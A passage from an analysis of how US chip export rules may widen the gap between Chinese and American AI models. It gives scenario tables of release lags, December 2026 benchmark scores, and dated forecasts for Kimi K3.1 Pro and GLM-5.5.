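| Nothing replaces it | 12 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Domestic chips replace half of it | 8 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| Training needs a third less computing power | 8 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| Both | 5.3 months | 5.7 months | 8.3 months |

Together, two fairly modest improvements would more than make up for the loss, but either could take longer than a release cycle. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the restrictions to limit access to chips in the short term and to give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development. This is the closest the coverage comes to a contrary forecast, and it gives a direction but no number of months.

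The same US rule also makes Chinese-designed chips harder to produce abroad. Foreign factories must presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls, and designers in China now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption. This matters to companies like Huawei, which is thought to have obtained components from TSMC through other firms. The rule does not affect chips made entirely in China.

A stockpile postpones the final result without changing it. If Moonshot has enough chips in reserve to train its next model on schedule, the first long interval begins one release later. The 90-day period for existing rentals has the same effect on a smaller scale, since a developer with a large training run already under way in November may be able to finish it.

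More efficient training helps developers keep up only if their competitors don't adopt it too. Epoch AI considers efficiency the main way for developers with little computing power to keep up. In the commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) points out that American companies have absorbed Chinese improvements in efficiency, and that some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost as well as ability. If both sides need a third less computing power, the frontier moves faster too, and the third row of the table is too optimistic. 祁 also sees limits to how much more efficient pretraining can help, because training models as agents takes enormous numbers of practice attempts.

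### The first weeks after the rule

On 6 December, 祁 noted that the top ten of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index no longer included a Chinese model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 62 each, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, 47. The gap had grown from 12 points in late October to 18. GLM-5.4, released two weeks earlier, had not overtaken Kimi on this index, although Zhipu had compared it with much larger models.

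祁 asks whether the United States has pulled ahead only because of the timing of releases or because the competition itself has changed. The argument for a structural change is that American companies increasingly use their best models to develop the next ones, while blocking the distillation that used to pass some of each advance on to China. In the simple model, the lag at release would then rise with every generation. 祁 thinks such a change matters more than any single ranking but does not yet find enough evidence that it has happened.

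The December ranking can't provide that evidence, because the November releases of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra widened the score gap but didn't change Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. Kimi had been on sale for only six weeks, about half of Moonshot's usual interval between releases.

Its lag will reach nine months on different dates depending on the index. On the Progress Index, closed models first matched it on 1 September 2026. On Epoch's, by the 162 points that a forum user reported for Kimi in November, the frontier passed it on 23 April. If no Chinese company releases a better model, the lag will develop like this:

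| Date | Lag on the Progress Index | Lag on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | 3.1 months | 7.5 months |
| 22 January 2027 | 4.7 months | 9 months |
| 31 March 2027 | 6.9 months | 11.3 months |
| 1 June 2027 | 9 months | 13.3 months |

On 22 January, Kimi K3.1 Pro will have been out for three months, a normal interval between Moonshot releases, so a nine-month lag on Epoch's index that day would not be evidence that the American measures were working. The same lag on the Progress Index in June would be much better evidence, because it would mean that no Chinese developer had improved on a model from October for more than seven months, the longest such wait in at least a year. The release of GLM-5.5 will be an earlier test. If it comes out by the end of March and is about three months behind the frontier, Zhipu will have had a one-time delay of a few months. If it is six or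 seven months behind despite the extra development time, Zhipu's development will also have slowed.
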